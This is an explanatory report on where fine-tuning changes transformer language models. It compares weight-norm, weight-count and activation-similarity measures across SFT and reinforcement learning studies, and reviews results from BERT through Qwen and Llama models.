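# Which transformer layers change most when fine-tuning teaches a model a new task

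## Layers, fine-tuning and three ways to measure change

Fine-tuning continues the training of a pretrained language model on a narrower task. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large general corpus. Fine-tuning then adjusts the same weights, the numbers that determine what the model computes, to make it better at a task such as translating, classifying reviews or solving mathematics problems. The weights are arranged in a stack of similar units called layers, and fine-tuning changes some layers more than others. Researchers have therefore asked which layers change most, and whether the newly learned skill is stored in those layers.

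On present evidence, fine-tuning usually changes a model's activations (the numbers computed between input and output) most in the late layers, near the output. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (Billa, 2026) found that change increased towards the output in 189 of 190 standard training runs. However, *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) found that training only middle layers often works as well as training every layer, and sometimes better. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (Li, Sen and colleagues, 2026) found only a weak correlation between how much a layer changes and how much the task depends on it.

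### What a layer does

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) has 96 layers and vectors with 12,288 entries. Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part. Attention moves information between tokens, so the vector for "it" can take in information from the vector for the noun "it" refers to. The feed-forward part, often called the MLP, then processes each token's vector separately.

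Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes an output and adds it to what is already there, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. Write x₀ for a token's starting vector, and aₗ and mₗ for the outputs of the attention and feed-forward parts of layer l. Then

xₗ = xₗ₋₁ + aₗ + mₗ

and the vector after the last layer is x₀ plus everything that the layers have added. In most models the feed-forward part takes the stream as its input after attention has added to it; in some, such as the Pythia family, both parts take the same input. The sum has the same form either way.

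After the last layer, and usually a rescaling step, the model multiplies the final vector by the unembedding matrix, which has a row for every token in the vocabulary. This produces a score, or logit, for each possible next token, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities.

The additive design affects any attempt to locate a change. If fine-tuning altered only the weights of layer 3 in a twelve-layer model, the activations after layers 1 and 2 would stay the same, but those from layer 3 onwards would generally all differ. Layers 4 to 12 would have the same weights as before but would receive different input. Comparing weights therefore shows which layers training changed, while comparing activations shows the accumulated effect of those changes at each layer.

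Models differ in their number of layers, so researchers compare positions by relative depth, which is a layer's number divided by the total. For example, layer 24 of 32 has a relative depth of 0.75. In this report, roughly the first 20% of layers are early, the next 60% are middle and the last 20% are late, a division Zhao and colleagues also use.

### What fine-tuning updates

In full fine-tuning every weight may change. Two common training signals can drive the process. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses prompts with written answers, and it adjusts the weights so as to raise

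Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

the log-probability of each answer token yₜ given the prompt x and the answer tokens before it. A model trained in this way learns to imitate the answers as they stand, wording and layout included.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model produces its own answers, a program checks whether each final result is correct, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely, so no written solutions are needed. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (Misra, Vinod and Dai, 2026) uses a common variant called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each one's reward with the others. If every answer in the group fails the check, the comparison provides no training signal, so the starting model must sometimes succeed before it can improve.

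SFT and RLVR settle what the model gets rewarded or corrected for. Which numbers the training may change is a separate choice, and full fine-tuning is expensive: the update has as many entries as the model, 175 billion in the case of GPT-3. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper way. Their method, low-rank adaptation, freezes a pretrained weight matrix W with d rows and k columns and adds the product of two small trainable matrices:

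W + BA, where B is d × r, A is r × k, and r is much smaller than d and k.

The layer's output for an input v becomes Wv + BAv. Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so BA is zero and the model at first behaves exactly as before. For a square matrix of GPT-3's width, W has 12,288 × 12,288 entries, about 151 million. With r = 4, the adapter has 4 × (12,288 + 12,288) = 98,304 entries, which is 1,536 times fewer. However, BA can have rank at most r, so the update can change the output in at most r independent directions.

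LoRA saves memory and also helps researchers study the role of layer depth. They can add adapters to chosen layers, leave the others unchanged and see how much of the task the model learns.

### Distance, sufficiency and causal importance

"Which layer matters most for the new task?" can mean at least three things, and each calls for its own experiment.

- **Distance:** how far did the layer move? One can subtract its old weights from its new ones and take the size of the difference, or run the same inputs through both models and compare activations with a similarity score such as centered kernel alignment (CKA).
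- **Sufficiency:** is training this layer alone enough? Here the experimenter freezes all other layers and compares the result with full fine-tuning.
- **Causal importance:** does the finished model need the layer? The test is to remove or corrupt the layer after training and measure how much performance on the task suffers.

A hypothetical four-layer model shows how the answers can differ. It answers addition questions written in words, such as "seventeen plus twenty-five", with 25% accuracy before fine-tuning and 80% after full fine-tuning. The right number counts as correct in any wording.

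| Layer | Weight change in full fine-tuning | Accuracy after training this layer alone | Accuracy of the fully fine-tuned model without this layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 60% | 62% |
| 2 | 2% | 79% | 58% |
| 3 | 1% | 35% | 12% |
| 4 | 6% | 30% | 74% |

Layer 3 could already add before fine-tuning, but only when the residual stream held the numbers in a form it could use. Layer 2 can learn to convert number words into that form, which is why training it alone almost matches full fine-tuning. In the full run, layer 1 also learned part of the conversion, so the model still works fairly well without layer 2. It fails without layer 3 because no other layer adds. Layer 4's weights changed most, but the layer learned to put "The answer is" before the number, a phrase the checker ignores. Measuring weight change would therefore pick out layer 4, training one layer with the others frozen would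 pick out layer 2, and removing one layer at a time would pick out layer 3.

Removing a layer tests whether the model needs that layer, whereas restoring its pretrained weights tests whether the model needs the changes fine-tuning made to it. In the invented model, restoring the old layer 3 would barely reduce performance because training hardly altered it, even though the model cannot do without the layer. A study may report either result as causal evidence.

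*A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (2026) reports that a phase of next-word prediction improved an encoder, a model that learns by filling in masked words. This phase was further pretraining on text, not fine-tuning on a task. Freezing layers 0 to 7 during the phase lowered the score on the final tasks from 61.6% to 59.3%, while freezing layers 8 to 14 lowered it only to 61.2%. The benefit therefore depended on training the early layers, but those layers were not enough by themselves. Copying them afterwards into a model that had not gone through the phase produced worse representations than either original model had, apparently because the receiving model's deeper layers had adapted to different early layers.

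### Two expectations about where a skill sits

An older view is that task learning happens in the late layers. Lee, Tang and Lin (2019), in *What Would Elsa Do?*, summarised the prevailing evidence at the time as showing that early layers extract universal features and later ones do task-specific modelling. Much of that evidence came from image recognition, where a network's first layers respond to edges and corners and its last layers to features of particular classes of object. Billa cites a 2014 study by Yosinski and colleagues that tested how well layers transfer between tasks and found the same progression from general to specific.

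For language models, the argument is that almost every task relies on grammar and word meaning, so changing the layers that handle them gains little. The last layers hold features fitted to the pretraining objective, and a new objective makes some of those features useless. The error signal also travels backwards from the output, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that it weakens on the way. People have commonly followed this reasoning by freezing the lower layers or placing adapters in the later ones, with some success. Lee and colleagues found that training about the last quarter of the layers in BERT and RoBERTa, two encoders from 2018 and 2019, kept roughly 90% of the quality of full fine-tuning on most of their tasks. However, most of those tasks required only a label or similarity score for one or two sentences, which is much less demanding than writing a worked solution to a problem.

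The rival expectation is that the middle layers do the computation and the late layers mostly turn its result into output. One reason is structural, since many later layers can build on what a middle layer adds to the residual stream, whereas the last layer's output goes straight to the unembedding. An update near the end can therefore change how the model expresses what it has already computed, but leaves few layers to compute anything new. Zhao and colleagues interpret their results this way, because training only the top fifth of the layers did poorly on mathematics. Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) report supporting evidence in *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape*, where weight change at a relative depth of about 0.6 correlated more strongly with accuracy gains than the larger changes nearer the output did.

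Some observations fit both expectations. When Zhao and colleagues used the activations of intermediate layers to predict the next token directly, accuracy stayed close to zero through most of the depth and rose steeply near the end. Supporters of the late-layer view can say that the answer forms there, while supporters of the middle-layer view can say that it existed earlier in a form the prediction step could not decode. Large changes in the late layers are just as ambiguous, since they could be the new skill or an adjustment of the output to the new task. The expectations differ more clearly on whether training only the late layers is enough. This should come close to full fine-tuning if the skill is learned late, but fall short on any task that needs new computation if the skill is learned in the middle. Both expectations could also be right, for different tasks.

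### A new skill or a new answer format

Fine-tuning can raise a benchmark score without giving the model a new ability. For example, if a checker accepts a number only if it follows a fixed marker, a model that solves the problem but omits the marker gets no credit. Fine-tuning on a few examples of the layout would then raise the model's score without improving its arithmetic.

A strong version of this idea is the superficial alignment hypothesis, that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining and later training teaches it which formats to use with users. Critics object that performance on many tasks keeps improving with much more training, which would be odd if the model lacked only the format. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) attribute part of the dispute to vague terms.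 They define a task's complexity at a given level of performance as the length of the shortest program that reaches that level. The shortest program may be much shorter if it can use a pretrained model whose weights don't count towards its length. Under this definition, the hypothesis is that many complex tasks become simple when the program can use a pretrained model.

Nobody can compute the shortest length, but any program that works gives an upper limit. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that programs of 151 kilobytes, including any training data or adapter weights inside them, were enough for strong performance on some of their tasks. This measure also accommodates the critics' observation, since getting the best performance out of a model that had only been pretrained typically took megabytes to gigabytes. So the line between skill and format is partly a matter of degree. This also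 makes it harder to locate an ability, because the layer where it sits may differ from the layer where a small change makes it usable, as with layers 3 and 2 in the invented model.

Misra and colleagues tried to separate the effect of learning the layout of a solution from that of learning arithmetic. They trained OLMo-2-1B, a one-billion-parameter model, on the GSM8K set of grade-school mathematics problems, and counted a problem as solved if at least one of two sampled answers was right. The model reached 35.00% with GRPO alone and 60.71% with SFT on correct worked solutions followed by GRPO. When they replaced the worked solutions with eight three-line examples that had the right layout but false arithmetic (one gave 26 as the sum of 655 and 115), the model reached 69.30% after GRPO. The false examples cannot have taught the model to add, so the gain of 34 points over GRPO alone must have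 come from the layout, or from what the layout made possible in the later reinforcement learning.

They conclude that SFT supplies the form and reinforcement learning discovers the reasoning. The first claim has better support than the second. Before any fine-tuning, the model already solved 22% of the problems at the first attempt, so GRPO may have made an existing ability more reliable instead of finding a new one. The comparison with correct worked solutions is also less secure than the comparison with no SFT. Eight examples with correct sums led to only 60.93%, and it is hard to see why correct sums should do worse than incorrect ones unless results vary a good deal between runs. All of these results come from one small model and one dataset.

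Studies of depth often compare layers by their accuracy on GSM8K or a similar benchmark. These comparisons are hard to interpret because a higher score after training the middle or late layers may reflect either better reasoning or more reliable formatting. Scoring answers regardless of format would help separate the two, as would giving the base model a few examples of the format in its prompt before measuring what fine-tuning adds.

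## Comparing weights before and after fine-tuning

Researchers can subtract a model's weights before fine-tuning from its weights afterward without running either version, so they can study models that other groups trained and published. However, two sensible ways of measuring the difference can rank the same layers in opposite orders.

### Absolute and relative change

The usual measure is the Frobenius norm. For a matrix W with entries wᵢⱼ,

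‖W‖ = √(Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ²),

which is the length of the vector one gets by writing out all the entries in a row. If W′ is the same matrix after fine-tuning, ‖W′ − W‖ is the distance it has moved. A layer has several matrices, and its weight change combines their distances:

Dₗ = √(Σ ‖W′ − W‖²), summed over the matrices W of layer l.

Zhao and colleagues applied this formula to the attention matrices alone when they found the largest changes in the top layers of OLMo 2 and Mistral-7B. The relative change divides the distance by the norm of the layer's original weights:

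Rₗ = Dₗ / √(Σ ‖W‖²).

Suppose a model has two layers, each with a single 2 × 2 matrix whose off-diagonal entries are zero.

| Layer | Diagonal before | Diagonal after | Norm before | Absolute change | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3, 0.4 | 0.33, 0.44 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 10% |
| 2 | 3, 4 | 3.06, 4.08 | 5 | 0.10 | 2% |

Layer 2's weights changed twice as much as layer 1's in absolute terms, but layer 1's changed five times as much relative to their original size. For any given input, layer 1's output is now 10% larger and layer 2's only 2% larger. A large absolute change in the late layers may therefore mean only that those layers had larger weights to begin with. The absolute change is still useful because a matrix's output for an input v can shift by at most ‖W′ − W‖ times the length of v. The absolute change also grows with the number of entries, which matters when comparing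 matrices of different shapes. If every entry changes by 0.001, the total change is twice as large for a matrix with four times as many entries.

In *LISA*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-2 and LLaMA-2-7B to follow instructions and averaged each layer's weight norm over training. With LoRA, the embedding (the table of starting vectors) or the output head (the unembedding matrix) often had a norm hundreds of times larger than those of the layers in between. Full fine-tuning showed no such marked skew. This suggests that LoRA and full fine-tuning distribute their updates differently, but the norm doesn't measure how far the weights moved. For example, two weights that go from (3, 4) to (4, 3) move by about 1.41 while their norm stays at 5.

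Pan and colleagues used the pattern to design a training method that always updates the embedding and the head, along with a few other layers chosen at random. *GRASS* (2026) argues that this fixed scheme cannot adapt to the task or the stage of training, and proposes choosing layers by the size of their gradients instead.

### How weight change varies with depth in supervised fine-tuning

Harada and colleagues provide the broadest evidence on SFT. They completed 1,059 of 1,070 training runs on twelve base models of roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters, from developers working mainly in English, Chinese or Japanese. The ten training datasets were all in English and covered general instructions, coding, mathematics and older language tasks such as answering questions about a passage. They trained each model on 1,000 examples from each dataset, once with full fine-tuning and once with LoRA. The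 team tested the fine-tuned models on twelve benchmarks, but reported mainly on ten of the base models because evaluation conditions for the other two were inconsistent.

In these runs, the link between weight change and accuracy gains peaked at a relative depth of about 0.6 (around layer 19 of 32), although the raw changes grew towards the output. The team calculated a Pearson correlation for each depth, which runs from −1 to 1. A high value means that runs that changed that layer more also tended to gain more accuracy. The relationship at depth 0.6 held within each of the base models. The pattern of weight changes was also most similar across models in the middle layers.

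They conclude that the middle layers are pivotal to the benefits of SFT, and suggest that training only those layers could be more efficient. The data support a weaker conclusion, that the size of a layer's change is a poor guide to how useful the change was. A correlation across fine-tuned models can't show that the layer at 0.6 produced the gains.

The training data affect both quantities. In this study, datasets from the FLAN collection made most benchmark scores worse, while the instruction sets Alpaca and UltraChat usually improved them. The datasets also differ in many other ways, including length. Examples average about 22 words in the FLAN knowledge set and about 397 in UltraChat. If longer examples moved the middle layers further and also taught the model to write fuller answers, the two quantities would rise together even if the model learned to write those answers in other layers.

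A run with larger updates overall will also tend to move the layers at 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 together, so the best predictor among them may just be the least noisy one. Correlation can also miss a layer that changes by about the same amount in every run. If the last layer moved by almost exactly 6% in every run and always learned the answer format, without which no answer gets credit, its correlation with the gains could be close to zero even though every gain depended on it. Testing for a causal role would require freezing the layers around 0.6 during training, or restoring their old weights afterwards, and measuring how much of the gain disappears.

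Harada and colleagues also used the activations to estimate the intrinsic dimension of the sentence vectors at each depth, which is roughly the number of independent directions needed to describe how the vectors vary. Fine-tuning hardly changed it in the lower half of the models, but raised it from about 0.6 of the model's depth to the output. They take this as a sign that updates in the middle layers expand the space the model uses. The increase coincides with the correlation peak, but layers before 0.6 may have contributed too, since the residual stream carries their changes forward.

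### Supervised fine-tuning compared with reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning usually moves the weights less. *Sparse but Critical*, a 2026 analysis of RLVR, compared the two methods on the same base models using a ratio that adds up absolute differences instead of squares:

σ = Σ|W′ − W| / (Σ|W| + Σ|W′|).

When the change is small, σ is about half the average relative change, because the weights appear twice in the denominator. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) reports a σ of 0.00143 for Qwen2.5-32B after reinforcement learning and 0.00347 after SFT. The gap was wider for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with 0.00136 after reinforcement learning and 0.00944 after SFT. SFT therefore changed the smaller model's weights by an average of nearly 2%, and reinforcement learning changed them by less than 0.3%.

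Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, give a theoretical reason. Because RLVR only reweights the model's own answers, each step keeps its output distribution close to the previous one. If the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far two distributions differ, is at most K for one small step, then the length of the weight update is at most about

√(2K/μ),

where μ measures how sensitive the output is to the weights in the least sensitive direction the update can take. SFT, by contrast, can pull the model towards text that it would rarely have written. The bound applies to a single step, however, and thousands of steps in a consistent direction can still add up to a long distance.

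*Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared published models with their base models and counted a weight as changed if it differed by more than 0.00001. Among the models trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, two SFT models had 3% and 22% of their weights unchanged, while three reinforcement learning models had 47%, 77% and 86% unchanged. Different groups trained these models with different data and settings, so the training method may not account for all of the gap.

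In the reinforcement learning models, Wu and colleagues found that changes were spread fairly evenly over the intermediate layers, meaning all those between the embedding and the output head. The embedding and head changed little, and the normalisation weights, which rescale activations, hardly changed at all. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) also made most of its changes in the intermediate layers, but it changed the output head substantially as well. Wu and colleagues attribute this to training on given answers, which is plausible because SFT has to raise the scores of whatever words those answers contain.

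Other measurements of the head are less clear. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) reports that, in models trained from Qwen3-14B, the largest shift in the head was slightly bigger after reinforcement learning than after one form of SFT. It concludes that reinforcement learning works mainly by reshaping the output layer, nearly the opposite of what Wu and colleagues found. But the largest shift could come from a few weights while most of the head barely changed.

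*What Broke & Why* (2026) fine-tuned all the weights of a 14-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning. The average relative change was 0.00114 in the attention matrices, 0.00106 in the feed-forward matrices and 0.00046 in the head. These figures fit the account by Wu and colleagues better, since the head changed less than half as much relative to its size as the layers did. They come from one training run, with no SFT model for comparison.

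### Rounding and the number of changed weights

Counting changed weights can rank layers differently from measuring the Euclidean distance they moved. Suppose two layers have a million weights each. In the first, only 100,000 weights change, each by 0.001. In the second, every weight changes by 0.0001. The first layer has moved 0.316 and the second only 0.1, even though ten times as many weights changed in the second. So although Wu and colleagues found that the changed weights were spread evenly across depth, some layers may still have moved much further than others.

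Rounding can hide small weight changes. Most current models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with 7 fraction bits. The gap between neighbouring representable values grows with the size of the number, from about 0.0000076 near 0.001 to about 0.00012 near 0.02. If training adds 0.00005 to a stored weight of 0.02, the update is less than half a gap, so rounding returns the weight to its old value. The same update moves a weight of 0.001 by six or seven gaps. Training software often keeps a more precise running copy in which small updates can accumulate, but a model published in bfloat16 contains only the rounded weights.

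A fixed threshold makes the problem worse. With a cut-off of 0.00001, a weight near 0.02 that moves to the next value bfloat16 can store counts as changed, but a weight near 0.001 that does the same counts as unchanged. Zhu and colleagues instead treat a weight as unchanged only if the difference is at most 0.1% of its size. Gaps between bfloat16 values are all wider than that, so only weights whose stored values are identical count as unchanged. By this rule, 53.8% of the weights in DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, a model trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics, are unchanged from its base model, whereas Wu and colleagues report 77.36% for the same pair.

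Papers can disagree by much more than that. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* reports that about 98% of parameters changed in every Qwen3-14B variant, whether the training was SFT or reinforcement learning. Zhu and colleagues report that 68.3% were unchanged in a reinforcement learning model trained from Qwen3-14B-Base. Differences in the starting model, number format or counting rule could all contribute. At the other extreme, *What Broke & Why* counted a weight as changed only if it moved by more than 1% of the standard deviation of its matrix's original weights, and found that none had. It concludes that the popular claim that reinforcement learning trains a small "subnetwork" depends on the threshold.

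Rounding only partly explains why weights stay unchanged. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate so that more updates exceeded the gap, most of the apparent sparsity disappeared, which implies that many of the unchanged weights had been receiving tiny updates. But the larger updates were not randomly distributed. The researchers compared five models trained from the same base by reinforcement learning, with different data and algorithms. In the thirteenth layer, 55% to 60% of the weights that changed in either of two models changed in both, depending on the matrix. The overlap expected by chance was 37% to 47%.

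They then rewrote the attention matrices in two layers of another model, Qwen3-4B-Base, in ways designed to preserve its behaviour. The overlap between training runs fell to chance in those two layers but stayed high elsewhere. So which weights change depends on how the pretrained model happens to be arranged, as well as on the task.

### Change by matrix type

A total for each layer also hides differences between its matrices. In Llama-3.1-8B and similar models, the feed-forward part has three of them. For an input h it computes

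W_down · (s(W_gate h) ⊙ (W_up h)),

where s is a smooth activation function and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The gate and up-projection matrices produce a long intermediate vector, whose entries researchers call neurons. The down-projection then turns this vector into the output that the layer adds to the residual stream.

In *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models*, Gurgurov, Bäumel and colleagues (2026) adapted Llama-3.1-8B to twelve languages with comparatively little training data, including Nepali. After training on Nepali text, the down-projections in later layers had changed 3 to 5 times as much as the gate and up-projections. They report the same pattern for the other eleven languages. They call the later down-projections the primary site of "re-wiring". In their interpretation, the gate and up-projections select features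 the model already has, while the down-projection learns to combine them into output for the new language.

Part of this result follows from the experiment's design. Gurgurov and colleagues measured how often each neuron was active on text in each of the twelve languages, selected those active mainly in a few languages, and trained only the weights attached to them. For Nepali, this meant 4,625 neurons and 56.8 million weights, or 0.71% of the model. Most of the selected neurons were in the upper layers, so few weights in the early layers could change, and the attention matrices were frozen. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether learning Nepali would change the late layers most if every layer could change freely.

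The selection of neurons doesn't explain the difference between the three feed-forward matrices in the same way. Each chosen neuron has one row in the gate matrix, one row in the up-projection and one column in the down-projection, each with 4,096 weights. Training could therefore alter about 19 million weights in each type of matrix, with equal numbers in the three matrices of every layer. The larger change in the down-projections reflects how this training went, although the reported changes are absolute, so differences in the original size of the weights could account for some of it.

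A control experiment also casts doubt on the importance of the late layers. Gurgurov and colleagues trained randomly chosen neurons, spread evenly over all layers and equal in number to the language-specific ones. Averaged over the twelve languages, the score for translation into English on one benchmark rose from 28.82 to 30.95, compared with 31.37 when they trained the language-specific neurons. The model could evidently learn much of what it needed to translate without concentrating its updates near the output. However, training the random neurons was worse at preserving what the model could already do. It lowered accuracy on a reading comprehension test from 66.52% to 59.82%, while training the language-specific neurons left it almost the same, at 66.84%.

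They also trained the matrices separately for six of the languages and averaged the results over several language tests:

| Trained weights of the selected neurons | Average of six languages | Nepali |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 31.92 | 27.06 |
| Up-projection only | 34.57 | 30.69 |
| Down-projection only | 34.42 | 28.66 |
| Gate and up-projection | 34.63 | 27.23 |
| Up- and down-projection | 35.83 | 29.72 |
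| All three | 36.23 | 32.65 |

On average, training the down-projection alone worked no better than training the up-projection alone, and for Nepali it produced less than half the gain. The figures for a single language are weak evidence, since adding the gate to the up-projection apparently removed almost all of the Nepali improvement, which is hard to explain except as noise. Still, if most of the learning had to happen in the down-projections, training them alone should have shown a clear advantage.

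### Large changes without effect, and small ones with a large effect

Under the feed-forward formula, a large change in weights can leave the model's output unchanged. For example, doubling a neuron's row in the up-projection and halving its column in the down-projection gives exactly the same layer output for every input. So does swapping two neurons, along with all their rows and columns. Training is unlikely to make exactly these changes, but parts of an update can cancel out in a similar way.

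A weight change can also have no effect because the layer's inputs never use the changed weight. If fine-tuning adds 0.1 to the lower right entry of a 2 × 2 matrix, the output for the input (1, 0) stays the same, while the second entry of the output for (0, 1) shifts by 0.1. Whether the change matters therefore depends on which inputs the layer receives. A shift of 0.1 can be enough to reverse the model's choice between two candidate answers if their scores are only 0.05 apart and the shift favours the lower-scoring one.

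Trained models show a similar mismatch between how much the weights change and how well the model performs. Zhu and colleagues compared two models trained from Qwen3-14B-Base, one with SFT and one with reinforcement learning, that performed equally well on the kind of mathematics they were trained on. SFT had left 18.8% of the weights unchanged, while reinforcement learning had left 68.3% unchanged. In another experiment, they restricted which of a smaller model's weights reinforcement learning could update. Learning went worst when it could update only the "principal" half, the weights with the largest values in a simplified, low-rank version of each matrix. Training the other half plus the principal weights that had small values, about 70% of the total, worked much better, and nearly as well as training all the weights.

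Two models may have changed in quite different ways even if each layer moved the same distance in both. Wu and colleagues compared pairs of models trained from the same base model with reinforcement learning on mathematics. In nearly every layer, the two models' weight updates were almost at right angles to each other. The distance each layer moved doesn't reveal whether the models found different ways to get better at mathematics, or whether most of the movement was incidental and a small shared part produced the improvement.

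## Comparing activations before and after fine-tuning

Because a change in weights may have little effect on what a model computes, researchers also compare activations. They run the same text through the model before and after fine-tuning, record the residual stream after every layer, and calculate how much the two recordings differ. The recordings usually differ most in the late layers, but some of that difference comes from earlier layers. The usual similarity scores can also be high despite a large change or low despite a small one.

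### Three ways to compare activations

Suppose both models read the same n tokens, and each layer produces a p-dimensional vector for every token. For a given layer, the original model's vectors form the rows of an n × p matrix X, and the fine-tuned model's vectors form the rows of Y. The researcher then needs a formula that compares X and Y and gives a single number.

Most researchers compare how a layer's token vectors are arranged relative to each other before and after fine-tuning, rather than comparing each token's new vector with its old one. If fine-tuning rotated all the vectors in a layer together, the distances and angles between them would stay the same, and the next layer could produce the same output as before if its weights were rotated to match.

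Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which comes from neuroscience, compares pairs of tokens. In a common version, one calculates the cosine similarity of every pair within each model,

Sᵢⱼ = xᵢ · xⱼ / (‖xᵢ‖ ‖xⱼ‖),

and then takes the Pearson correlation between the two models' lists of pair similarities. The score is close to 1 if tokens with similar vectors in the original model still have similar vectors after fine-tuning.

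Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA) also compares pairs, but uses dot products, so the lengths of the vectors count as well. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed it for neural networks. After subtracting each column's mean from X and Y, one calculates

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm. The numerator equals the sum, over all pairs of tokens, of their dot product in X times their dot product in Y. The score runs from 0 to 1 and doesn't change if one rotates either set of vectors or multiplies all of them by the same number.

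The next layer could also undo any other invertible linear transformation. But Kornblith and colleagues proved that a measure unaffected by all of these transformations can't distinguish between sets of activations once the vectors have at least as many entries as there are examples (provided the examples are linearly independent). It would be useless for comparing, say, 1,000 sentences in a model whose vectors have 4,096 entries.

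Procrustes distance looks for the rotation or reflection Q that brings Y as close as possible to X, and measures the remaining gap:

d(X, Y) = min ‖X − YQ‖, so that d² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖∗,

where ‖·‖∗ is the sum of a matrix's singular values. If one first centres both matrices and scales them to a norm of 1, the distance runs from 0 for identical arrangements to about 1.41.

If four tokens have the vectors (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and fine-tuning triples the first coordinate, the vectors become (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The matrices XᵀX, YᵀY and YᵀX are then diagonal, with entries (2, 2), (18, 2) and (6, 2) respectively, so CKA is (36 + 4) / (√8 × √328) ≈ 0.78. The table compares this with two simpler changes.

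| Change to the four vectors | RSA | CKA | Procrustes distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation by 90° | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| All lengths doubled | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| First coordinate tripled | 1 | 0.78 | 0.46 |

The tripling doesn't affect RSA because none of the four vectors changed direction. None of the measures changes under the rotation, even though it leaves every token's vector at right angles to its old one. Ignoring rotation makes sense when comparing two networks trained separately, since their coordinates needn't match. But a fine-tuned model starts with the original's coordinates. If one layer rotated its output and the next kept its old weights, the next layer would receive input it couldn't use, yet the rotated layer would still get perfect scores.

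### Early findings from BERT

Most of the evidence that fine-tuning mainly changes late layers comes from work on BERT and similar encoders. In *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned the 12-layer version of BERT on three tasks. In dependency parsing, the model finds which word each word in a sentence depends on grammatically. In MNLI, it judges whether one sentence follows from another, and in SQuAD, it marks the answer to a question in a passage.

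The researchers used representational similarity analysis (RSA) with cosine similarity to compare the activations for 5,000 randomly chosen tokens from Wikipedia sentences before and after fine-tuning. To reduce the effect of chance, they pretrained BERT from scratch three times and averaged the results. They also repeated the fine-tuning with more layers frozen each time, starting with those closest to the input.

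| Task | Where activations departed from the original | Effect of freezing layers from the input upwards |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | Mostly at the very end; similarity was still 0.84 in the second-to-last layer | Little loss until freezing reached the last two layers |
| SQuAD | Sharply after layer 7 | Clear loss with three or fewer layers left to train |
| Dependency parsing | From layers 4 and 5 | Faster loss than on the other tasks |

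The freezing results match the similarity scores well. Tasks that changed the activations only near the output needed only a few trainable layers there, while parsing changed more of the model and needed more trainable layers. This suggests that late layers change most in all three tasks, but that the tasks differ greatly in how much of the model changes.

However, BERT can also learn MNLI in its early layers. In another experiment, Merchant and colleagues removed the top layers and fine-tuned the rest. A model with only the first three to six layers (the paper mentions both numbers) came close to the full model's performance, even though fine-tuning the full model barely changes the activations in the first half of BERT.

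The amount of change also depended on the text used for the comparison. After fine-tuning on MNLI, activations changed much more on MNLI sentence pairs than on Wikipedia sentences, and the pattern was the same for SQuAD. The trend was similar for single sentences or questions from those datasets, so the input format wasn't the only cause. The same fine-tuned model can therefore appear less changed on general text than on text from its task.

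In *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, Zhou and Srikumar (2021) examined how much of the original arrangement survives in the late layers. They used tasks in which the model assigns labels, such as parts of speech. In 12-layer BERT, on four of their five tasks, the vectors for each label formed a single cluster that didn't overlap with the others. They measured the distance between every pair of clusters (45 distances for ten labels) and correlated the distances before fine-tuning with those after.

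The correlation stayed above 0.5 even in the late layers, although the clusters there had moved much further. In a two-dimensional projection of the part-of-speech clusters' movement, the values ranged from −3 to 3 in layer 2 and from −12 to 13 in layer 12. Zhou and Srikumar conclude that fine-tuning only "slightly" changes even the higher layers, which seems to understate the change. At a correlation of 0.5, the old distances account for only a quarter of the variation in the new ones. The correlation would also be 1 even if every distance doubled, and it doesn't capture any rearrangement within a cluster.

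A linear classifier could already separate the labels before fine-tuning, so it's surprising how much further apart fine-tuning pushed the clusters. This also affected other tasks. Part-of-speech tagging treats all prepositions alike, and fine-tuning on it drew together the clusters for different functions of prepositions. A new classifier trained to distinguish those functions was 83.24% accurate when using the fine-tuned model's last-layer activations, compared with 87.75% when using the original model's activations.

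Merchant and colleagues say that their analysis doesn't explain why later layers change more. Like Zhao and colleagues, they suggest that a weakening error signal may be the cause. Billa's 240-run study addresses this possibility by controlling the size of the updates.

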